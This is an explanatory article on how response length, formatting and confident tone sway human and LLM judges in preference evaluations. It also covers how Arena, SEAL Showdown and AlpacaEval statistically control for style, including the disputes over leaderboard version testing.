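| Which model did raters prefer overall? | Only if the rate is below 50% | The tie share, or wins and losses separately |
| Could the result be luck? | No | An interval for net preference that allows for shared raters |
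| Is the model about as good as its opponent? | No | A margin fixed in advance and enough prompts to test it |
| Were the tied responses good ones? | No | A separate grade for each response |
| Did one model do better than another in a different study? | No | The same prompts, the same judge and the same tie option |
| Would real users have the same preferences? | No | Prompts from real use and raters who resemble the users |
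| Did the small dataset cause the result? | No | An opponent with the same base model |

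## How length, formatting and confident tone sway raters

A preference rate measures how often raters chose a response, but not why they chose it. They may have found it more useful, or they may have liked that it was longer, tidier or sounded more confident.

When a study compares two models, a feature such as length is a confound if it differs between the models, affects raters' verdicts, and isn't part of the quality the study is meant to measure. Bullet points, for example, can't favour either model if both use them equally often or if raters don't care about them.

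Whether a feature such as layout should count towards an answer's quality depends on the question being asked. A company choosing an assistant for its customers may count clear layout as part of a good answer. Someone who wants to know whether a thousand examples can match the substance of GPT-4's answers has to judge substance separately from layout. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that alignment mainly teaches format. If raters preferred LIMA's answers for their format, that would be evidence that a small dataset can teach format well, but much weaker evidence that the answers were as correct or as useful as those of the models it was compared with.

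### Why length is a hard case

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg and gets two answers:

- Answer A: "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."
- Answer B: "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. Seven minutes gives a softer yolk. Timing matters, because an egg's texture depends on how long you cook it."

Answer B has 30 words and answer A has 11. B's sentence about the softer yolk helps some readers, though it is little use to someone who wants a firm yolk, and its sentence about timing adds nothing. If a rater prefers B, we can't tell from the word count which sentence was responsible. Length bias is only the part of the preference that the content doesn't justify.

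People tend to choose longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The responses users preferred averaged 192 words, and the ones they rejected averaged 160. Users also tended to prefer responses with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and chose the longer response 60.2% of the time.

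Neither figure measures length bias alone. If stronger models write longer answers, raters chose some of the long answers because they were better.

The annotators' other ratings show that something besides accuracy often decides a comparison. They spent about 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when necessary. They called a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs, but on overall quality in only 13.8%. In at least 58.6% of pairs, they named a better response without finding either one more truthful. Some of those choices must have rested on real merits such as relevance, but length and layout could have influenced many of them.

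### Confident answers and the errors people miss

Researchers have to vary a feature deliberately to find out whether it changes people's judgments. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) did this for assertiveness and complexity in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used a hidden instruction to tell the model to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use simple words. A baseline version had no such instruction.

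The team collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses, using workers from the online platform Prolific. One group of workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and another rated how assertive and complex each response was.

| Instruction to the model | Average quality score |
|---|---|
| Complex language | 3.86 |
| Assertive | 3.84 |
| None | 3.75 |
| Simple language | 3.25 |
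| Cautious | 2.95 |

Asking models to sound more confident raised the score only slightly, perhaps because they already sounded confident. The score fell a lot when they were asked to express doubt, but part of that drop may be due to refusals, which that instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.

The three researchers also checked 300 responses for errors themselves and compared their findings with the crowd workers', leaving out refusals. The crowd workers missed many factual errors and many places where a response misrepresented information from the prompt, especially in assertive responses. Their rates for these two kinds of error were 22 and 17 points below the researchers' for assertive responses, compared with 5 and 8 points below for cautious ones.

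Crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in baseline ones, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer. They noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew their own hypothesis when they labelled the sample, and they describe their labels as a useful estimate, not an unbiased standard. But their bias would have to be large to explain why the gap between their labels and the crowd workers' changes so much with the tone of the response.

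The crowd's estimate of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex responses. Complex language and assertive language each made responses seem less repetitive than they were.

Across all the responses, quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't establish that assertiveness raises quality scores, because a good answer may sound assertive as a result of being good.

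Asking raters about each kind of error separately may not be enough. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with the wrong prompt. This made the responses less relevant but no less accurate, yet raters gave them lower marks for factual accuracy. A bad first impression apparently lowers ratings of specific qualities, and a good impression from a confident tone could plausibly raise them. In that experiment, refusing to answer also lowered overall quality scores much more than factual errors did.

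### Wrong answers against short ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how people weigh a factual error against an answer that is short or badly written. They chose 40 Vicuna questions that require no special expertise, had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each, and edited answers that lacked the intended flaw. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Other answers were factually correct but imitated someone still learning English.

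On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons, covering every pairing in both orders. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the same comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also served as judges. The table gives Elo ratings for five of the 12 kinds of answer. A kind of answer rated 100 points above another has an expected score of 64% against it, counting each tie as half a win.

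| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |

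Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from crowd workers by 121 points, while adding several major factual errors lowered it by only 66. The workers therefore rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, with an expected score of 58% for the long answers. They rated the long answers with major errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, which is close to an even split.

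The paper's abstract presents the leniency towards factual errors as a general finding, but the groups of raters differed. The experts rated short answers and ungrammatical answers well above those with major errors. GPT-4 and Claude-1 penalised major errors more than shortness, but less than bad grammar. The expert ratings are imprecise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. LIMA's human raters were crowd workers, so the first column is the most relevant to its results.

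Some crowd workers may have been careless, even though the form made them wait 20 seconds before answering. Random verdicts would pull every rating towards 1,000 and make real differences look smaller, but they wouldn't, on their own, put seriously wrong answers above short correct ones.

Wu and Aji also asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones overall, but on accuracy alone it rated the short correct answers higher, by 1,158 to 993. A separate question about accuracy does little if raters don't check facts, and crowd workers still rated the long answers with errors as more accurate, by 1,036 to 963.

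Length bias is only part of the effect of length in this study. A 100-word answer about stress has room for twice as much good advice as a 50-word one, and raters may want that advice. To separate this preference from length bias, a researcher needs answers that get longer without getting better.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to create pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. They used a language model to rewrite answers with more of that feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). To lengthen an answer, for example, the model could add redundant phrases.

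Rewriting can also improve or damage an answer by accident. The team therefore had the model rewrite the new version again with less of the feature, so both answers in a pair came from the same rewriting model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority verdict counted.

People liked these features much less than you would expect from the votes on natural responses. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 across the five features, which indicates a slight dislike. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time.

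Lists were probably an exception. Reward models strongly favoured the version with a list, and their choice differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs, so people must have chosen the list in most cases too. Similarly, in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

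The preference for longer answers in Chatbot Arena is compatible with a dislike of padding. People may like long answers because most of them are more helpful, and dislike extra words that don't help.

A smaller experiment gives weaker evidence that raters prefer formatted answers. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Even if all 60 verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 12.5 points, so their true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%, which includes both no preference and a fairly strong one.

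### Where LLM judges differ from people

Many studies of small fine-tuning datasets rely on an LLM judge, and the LIMA study used GPT-4 as a second annotator. Human and LLM judges often react differently to the same features, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Soumik gave the same 30 pairs to five LLM judges. Four of them chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that markdown has no real advantage in readability and that the four judges are biased. Thirty pairs are too few to rule out a modest advantage, or to show that the judge at 73% differs from people. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for a judge that chose markdown in 29 of the 30 pairs.

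Zhang and colleagues found an even broader preference for formatting in GPT-4 Turbo. They removed a single feature from responses that had it and had the model compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. With ties counted as half a win, the model preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75%, and the one with a list 75.75%. The Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, showed no preference for emojis or links.

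LLM judges and people differ less on length, but the difference appears in several datasets. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 judges on the pairs their annotators compared. On average, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for the annotators, and ten of the 12 chose it more often than people did. When the two lengths differed by less than a quarter, judges and people favoured the longer response about equally when judging overall quality. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it more often than people did, by 9.1 percentage points. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so part of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.

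*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examines cases in which an LLM judge disagreed with the human choice on questions that need long answers. GPT-4o had picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases (59%), Gemini 2.5 Flash in 248 of 432 (57%), and Llama 4 in 232 of 431 (54%). If length had nothing to do with the disagreements, all three figures should be near 50%, and only Llama 4's is close enough for chance to explain easily. However, many of the human choices come from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where voters may never have compared the two answers.

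Length bias also varies between LLM judges. Soumik tested the five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +44 points for Llama 3.3 70B, +40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −4 for GPT-4o and −12 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures contradict one of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges prefer concise answers. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five models usually chose the complete answer.

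| Comparison | People | LLM judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter response (Mikhailov and colleagues) | 60.2% chose the longer | 64.9% on average | The content also differs |
| Correct answer of 100 or 50 words (Wu and Aji) | 67% for the longer (crowd), 68% (experts) | 90% (GPT-4), 82% (Claude-1) | The longer answer may be more useful; Elo ratings imply these percentages |
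| Markdown or plain prose (Soumik) | 57% chose markdown | 53% to 97% | 30 pairs and two annotators |
| Sycophantic or neutral version (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | About 50% chose the sycophantic one | About 75% to 85% | 100 pairs; a language model wrote both versions |

Part of the reason may be that LLM judges call fewer ties. Mikhailov and colleagues looked at cases where the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In 57% of them, the annotator had called a tie and the judges had picked a winner. A judge that picks between two equally good answers has to base the choice on something other than quality, and length and formatting are easy to detect.

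The wording of the task may also affect how much length sways raters. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 gives one general verdict, the responses it preferred were 36% longer than those it rejected. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, the preferred responses were only 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings reduced the influence of format. This is plausible but unproven, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

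### Whether style lifted LIMA's rates

A model fine-tuned on long, uniform, well-formatted answers learns several of the features that raters tend to reward. LIMA's filters, for example, removed all short Stack Exchange answers.

LIMA may also have learned a confident tone from its training data. The filter against first-person answers would have removed most answers containing phrases such as "I think" or "in my experience", which are common ways to express doubt. wikiHow instructions rarely express much doubt either. This is a guess from the training data, since nobody seems to have measured how assertive LIMA's responses were.

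Style may not have raised LIMA's rates. It helps a model in a comparison only if the opponent has less of it, and some of LIMA's opponents may have had more. RLHF trains a model towards what raters like, and reward models very easily learn to favour formatting. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists to a reward model's training data, the model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, though these pairs made up only about 0.7% of the data. They then trained Llama 3 8B with several reward models, and each time Llama produced more bold text and lists.

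Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that RLHF also affects tone. At equal quality scores, responses from Llama 2 13B, which had RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from the other models they tested. The models differed in other ways too, so RLHF may not be the cause. GPT-4 and Claude may have sounded more polished and confident than LIMA, which would have lowered LIMA's preference rates against them.

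The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most likely to have been affected by length. The two assistants share a base model, but Alpaca was trained on responses about a tenth as long. With ties counted as half a win, LIMA scored 63.5% against it. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers gave a correct 100-word answer an expected score of 67% against a correct 50-word one. If LIMA's responses were usually at least twice as long as Alpaca's, a preference of that size could account for the whole result. Even then, the preference might have been justified, because LIMA's longer answers may have been more helpful.

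The 9-point lead over DaVinci003 is small enough for a weaker preference to explain. Suppose the two models were equally good, raters called a tie on 21% of prompts, and they chose the longer response in 60% of the remaining cases. Suppose also that LIMA's response was the longer one in 80% of cases. Its share of the decided comparisons would be

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

That makes 44% wins and 35% losses across all prompts, the same as LIMA's result. The 60% is close to what Mikhailov and colleagues measured, but the 80% is invented. If LIMA's response had been the longer one in only 20% of cases, the same preference would have lowered its result by about 9 points, and its real advantage over DaVinci003 would be larger than in the published figures.

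In the LIMA study, GPT-4 gave wider margins than human raters did, both where LIMA led and where it trailed. LLM judges often favour long answers more than people do, but the wider margins are weak evidence of that bias. Wu and Aji found that LLM judges were also generally more decisive than people, which would widen the margins in both directions whether or not length had any effect.

Without response lengths, the published rates can't settle the matter. Better evidence would include:

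- The length of every response from all six systems, matched to the verdict on each prompt. Averages alone could mislead, since a few very long responses can raise a model's average without affecting most comparisons.
- The number of headings, lists and bold phrases in each response, and whether raters saw formatted text or the raw markdown symbols.
- Ratings of how assertive each response sounds, from people who don't also judge its quality.
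- A repeat of the comparison with edited responses that keep their content but have similar lengths and the same plain layout. Both models' responses should go through the same editing, so that the editing itself doesn't favour one.
- A second version of LIMA, trained on the same prompts with shorter and plainer responses that contain the same advice. If raters liked it as much as the original, style could explain little of LIMA's success.

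In the closest existing test of such a change, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-3.5 add detail and formatting to long Alpaca responses. But an LLM judged the results, so human raters might have reacted less strongly.

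## Adjusting preference results for length and style

Evaluators who suspect that length or layout decides comparisons can change the test before anyone votes or correct the results afterwards. Changing the test is simpler, but each change has a drawback.

### Changing the test

The most direct remedy is to make the responses equally long, for example by asking both models for about 200 words. But few users give such an instruction, and a model that is bad at hitting a word count may lose for that reason alone. Length instructions can also change a result substantially. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers with those it gave when asked to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. An LLM judge preferred the concise answers to the usual ones 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers 64.3% of the time.

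A researcher can remove layout from the comparison by telling both models to write plain paragraphs, or by stripping the headings, bold text and list markers from finished responses. Stripping takes little effort and doesn't change the models' behaviour. However, a recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, so removing the numbers makes the response less useful. Stripping can also make a list read like badly written prose, which penalises the model that relied on lists.

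A third option is to leave the responses unchanged and compare them within length bands. The researcher calculates a model's win rate separately for prompts where it gave the longer response and prompts where it gave the shorter one, then averages the two rates. In the invented case where length alone gave LIMA 56% of the decided comparisons with DaVinci003, LIMA wins 60% in one band and 40% in the other. The average is 50%, as it should be for equal models.

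This adjustment makes the win rate less precise. With 237 decided comparisons, the smaller band has only about 47, and the margin of error on LIMA's win rate grows from about 6 points to 8. If LIMA gave the longer response on 95% of prompts, the smaller band would have about 12 comparisons and the margin would be about 14 points. Two bands are also crude, because a response one word longer counts the same as one three times as long.

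### The Bradley–Terry model

A regression can use the exact length difference in every comparison. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use to compare two responses. Applied to whole systems, it gives each one a strength β, and in log-odds it becomes

log-odds that A beats B = ln(P/(1 − P)) = β_A − β_B

where P is the chance that A wins.

In LIMA's human evaluation, for example, LIMA beat Alpaca 65B by 53 to 26 with ties excluded, so its strength is higher by ln(53/26), or 0.71. Bard beat LIMA by 42 to 33, so Bard's strength is 0.24 above LIMA's. Bard is therefore 0.95 above Alpaca, and the model predicts that it would win 72% of decided comparisons between them, although LIMA's raters never compared the two.

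Only differences in strength matter, so adding the same number to every β changes nothing. To put the strengths on the Elo scale, leaderboards usually multiply them by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and add a constant. On that scale, Bard's lead over Alpaca would be about 166 points.

When many systems have been compared with each other, no set of strengths will match every observed win rate exactly. The fitting procedure instead finds the strengths that make the verdicts most probable. If the current strengths give Bard a 72% chance of winning, the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33, when Bard wins and −ln 0.28, or 1.27, when it loses. The procedure adjusts the strengths until the average loss across all verdicts is as low as possible.

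A model that gives each system a single strength can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fits this model to its visitors' votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count. Each vote becomes a row of data that records the winner and has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. A logistic regression then estimates the models' strengths from these rows, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes.

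Unlike LIMA's crowd workers, Arena's voters write the prompts themselves and know what they wanted. But nobody chooses the prompts to be representative, and each pair of models gets a different set. Arena once used Elo ratings (University of Michigan, 2025), but it now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

### Adding terms for style

In August 2024, LMSYS added four features of the responses to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The equation becomes

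log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's response has, and each γ measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The adjusted strengths of two models then predict the result of a comparison between them when every z is zero.

LMSYS calculates z for length by dividing the difference between the two responses' lengths by their sum and then normalising the result. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens give a ratio of 0.02, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but readers will notice it much more in the second.

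| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If the features were normalised to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a response that is relatively longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. With the same increase in lists instead, it would win less than 51%.

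The coefficient for lists in the table falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Long responses tend to have more lists, so without the length term, the coefficient for lists mostly reflected the effect of length. The remaining coefficients may likewise include the effects of features that LMSYS didn't measure.

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
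|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The top model stayed first, but the middle of the ranking changed considerably. Before the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and afterward they ranked well below it. Some models moved more under the markdown control than under the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient, because how far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is. A model that uses many lists can gain a lot from a small preference for lists repeated in every vote.

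LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the response. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length again had the largest coefficient, 0.238. The tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative to +0.029 for very positive, and the emoji coefficient was almost zero. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

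Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, but these raw win rates don't separate tone from the quality of the models that used it. Arena suggests that users sometimes ask for very negative responses, with prompts such as "Roast me". Tone can also coincide with errors. The post's example of a negative response scolds the user over a puzzle about a girl's sisters, then answers seven when the correct answer is one. A voter who rejected it may have objected more to the wrong answer than to the tone.

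### Showdown and the effect of waiting

Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat application, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). During a conversation, the application offers users a comparison between their current model and another one, with both names hidden. They can choose the left response, the right response, "both good" or "both bad". LIMA's form combined the last two into a single tie option. Scale AI's ranking still counts each as half a win.

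Length had a large effect here too. The left-hand response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI controls for length, markdown, the difference in loading time, and whether a model was already part of the conversation. With only the length control, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. With all the style controls, GPT-5 Chat came first.

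Users preferred slower responses. Scale AI guesses that people associate a longer wait with more thorough thinking. If so, controlling for waiting time corrects for a false impression of quality. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, and if that reasoning improves the answer, the control also removes credit for the improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh under this control alone. In Scale AI's data, thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts, which were fairly rare.

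Controlling for markdown alone had an unusual benefit for OpenAI's o3, which rose from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had used each model's output exactly as the API returned it, and o3 often returned plain text, so part of its low rank came from the way the test ran the model.

### What Arena does now

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model, with added features for style control. LMArena has published the ranking code, including the style-controlled version, so outsiders can run it on the data LMArena releases. Style control may well be the default for most text rankings, but the evidence is indirect. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the web search ranking would default to the ordinary model because style had different effects there. One set of style coefficients therefore doesn't suit every task.

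Arena has since added other corrections to the regression. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias. It also gives less weight to votes for frequently shown models, and removes repeated prompts, attempts to discover a model's identity, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Arena now shows each model's rank with the range of ranks that the uncertainty in the scores allows.

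Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* in July 2026 that it also ranks models automatically, using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences. Reward models easily learn to favor certain formatting, so these rankings need their own check for style bias.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether a model's responses to 805 instructions are better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. Users noticed that developers could raise a model's score by making it more verbose, so Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length.

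They fit a regression with three parts:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = strength difference + φ·tanh(d/s) + κ·h

The second part is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge reacts to the difference for this model. Going from long to very long should matter less than going from short to long, so this part uses the tanh function, which flattens out, reaching 0.76 when d equals s and 0.995 when d is three times s. In the third part, h is the difficulty of the instruction, and κ lets difficulty affect the model and the baseline differently.

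After fitting its regression, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, calculates the evaluated model's chance of winning on each of the 805 instructions, and averages these chances. The result is still a win rate, and a model compared with itself still scores 50%.

The correction made the score much harder to inflate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. An older GPT-4 version, whose responses were about half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Alpaca 7B, which had learned from short responses, rose from 2.6% to 5.9%. Its short responses had hidden some of its quality, but it still lost most comparisons with the baseline.

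Dubois and colleagues also compared the new scores with Arena's human ranking. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

This result concerns an LLM judge, so it doesn't show that people's votes need the same correction. Arena had no style control at the time of the comparison, so its voters were free to favour long responses. Setting the judge's length effect to zero brought it closer to these voters, probably because its length bias had been stronger than theirs, but their length effect wasn't zero.

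The same paper compared its method with two alternatives. The length-balanced rate uses the two bands described above. The length-normalised rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. This is simple, but the result is no longer a true win rate.

| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation across concise, normal and detailed prompts | Points gained by cheating |
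|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column refers to a trick that works only on adjusted scores. A developer cuts most of a model's responses to a few characters and keeps only the best ones at full length. The shortened responses lose nearly every time, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. With this trick, GPT-4's responses had a raw rate of 3.7% and an adjusted rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then penalised large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before it attributes them to length. That reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

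### How a 60% win rate becomes 53%

Suppose raters compare models A and B on 1,000 prompts and choose a winner every time. A's response is longer on 800 prompts and wins 520 of these, or 65%. On the other 200, A's response is shorter and wins 80, or 40%. Overall, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let z be +1 when A's response is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and let β be A's lead in strength. The log-odds of 65% and 40% are 0.619 and −0.405, so

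β + γ = 0.619

β − γ = −0.405

Adding the equations gives β = 0.107, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.512. With the length term at zero, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.107), or 53%.

The adjustment also changes the conclusion. The 95% interval for the raw rate is about 57% to 63%, a clear win for A. For the adjusted rate it is about 49% to 57%, so the data no longer establish which model is better. The adjusted interval is wider because the estimate depends heavily on the 200 prompts where A was shorter.

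If A had always given the longer response, the data would provide only the first equation. A strength of 0.619 with no length effect would fit perfectly, and so would a strength of zero with a length effect of 0.619. More votes of the same kind wouldn't separate the two effects. The data must include both longer and shorter responses from each model, or the analyst has to get the length effect from another source.

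Arena estimates one length coefficient from all pairs of models, so a model that is always verbose gets a correction based largely on how voters treated other models. This works if length affects votes equally in all those comparisons. But voters may like length in an essay and dislike it in an answer to an arithmetic problem, and Arena's finding about web search is evidence that style effects depend on the task.

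The same approach could have been used for LIMA's study if Zhou and colleagues had published response lengths alongside the verdicts. The study's five comparisons produced about 1,158 human verdicts with a winner, enough for a rough estimate of a single length effect shared across all five.

### When the correction removes too much or too little

Longer responses can be better. In the example above, A's longer responses may have won partly because they included a warning or a worked step that B left out. If half of the length effect reflected such content, a fair correction would lower A's rate only to about 56%. The verdicts alone don't show what the share is, because they would be the same whether raters liked the extra content or just the extra words. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes a response both longer and more likely to be correct.

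The adjusted rate therefore estimates only which model would win if the responses were equally long and everything else stayed the same. But a model that had to write half as much would also produce different content, so a company choosing an assistant may care more about the raw rate.

The estimates are also observational. Nobody assigned response lengths at random, so prompts that lead to long responses may differ from other prompts in ways that affect which response wins. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials.

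The correction can also remove too little. The 2024 regression had no term for tone, and the 2025 version still had none for how confident a response sounds, although confidence makes people miss factual errors. A developer who knows which features a leaderboard controls for can also train a model to please voters in ways the leaderboard doesn't measure. Publishing the raw and adjusted results side by side is therefore best. If both favour the same model, the measured features probably didn't decide the comparison, but if they disagree, someone has to read the responses.

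### Which version of a model gets the score

A style correction can't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the version of Maverick on Arena was a different one, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, said it would add the publicly available version, and changed its rules.

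Controlling for sentiment lowered the experimental version's rank, but a regression can only estimate how that version would do with a plainer style. It can't predict the score of the released version, whose responses may also differ in content. Finding that score required collecting votes on the model that people could download.

A few weeks later, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues made a broader complaint. They argued that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best score. They also argued that proprietary developers had access to more of the voting data, which could help them tailor models to the leaderboard, and that Arena had retired many models without notice. The study grew out of the researchers' own experience. In a passage Willison quotes, they say their open model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer comparisons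 than proprietary ones. Arena has an interest in the dispute too, since it sells evaluations to model developers.

In its response, Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It had helped Cohere, the company behind Aya Expanse, test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also disputed several of the paper's numbers. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the researchers had arrived at 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's 112% gain from training on Arena data was measured on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an LLM judge rather than by human voters.

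The most important disagreement is over how much a company gains by publishing the best of many scores. The paper reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's side, argues that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

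A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of this effect. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical versions will be too high by 2.25 standard errors on average, or about 14 points. For 20 identical versions to produce a gain of 100 points, each score would need a margin of error of about 105 points. Arena cites real private scores with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, and at a margin of 27, the highest of 20 scores would be about 26 points too high. The bias is modest but big enough to matter between close competitors when votes are few.

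That calculation assumes identical versions, but companies test different ones. Arena argues that any large gain must then come from a better model, and that it is good to help companies find their best model. This is true if "better" means that Arena's voters like it more. If one of 20 versions is just more cheerful and confident than the others, choosing it will raise the score, even after thousands of fresh votes, without making the answers more correct. Style terms would remove only the part of that gain that comes from the features they measure.

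Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address some of these problems. Developers may still test several unreleased versions under code names and receive the results privately, but if they release a model after such a test, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies that get an early score on the public leaderboard must confirm in writing that they will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if they don't. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allowed developers to choose a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions that can change its style without training. The current rules no longer mention this option.

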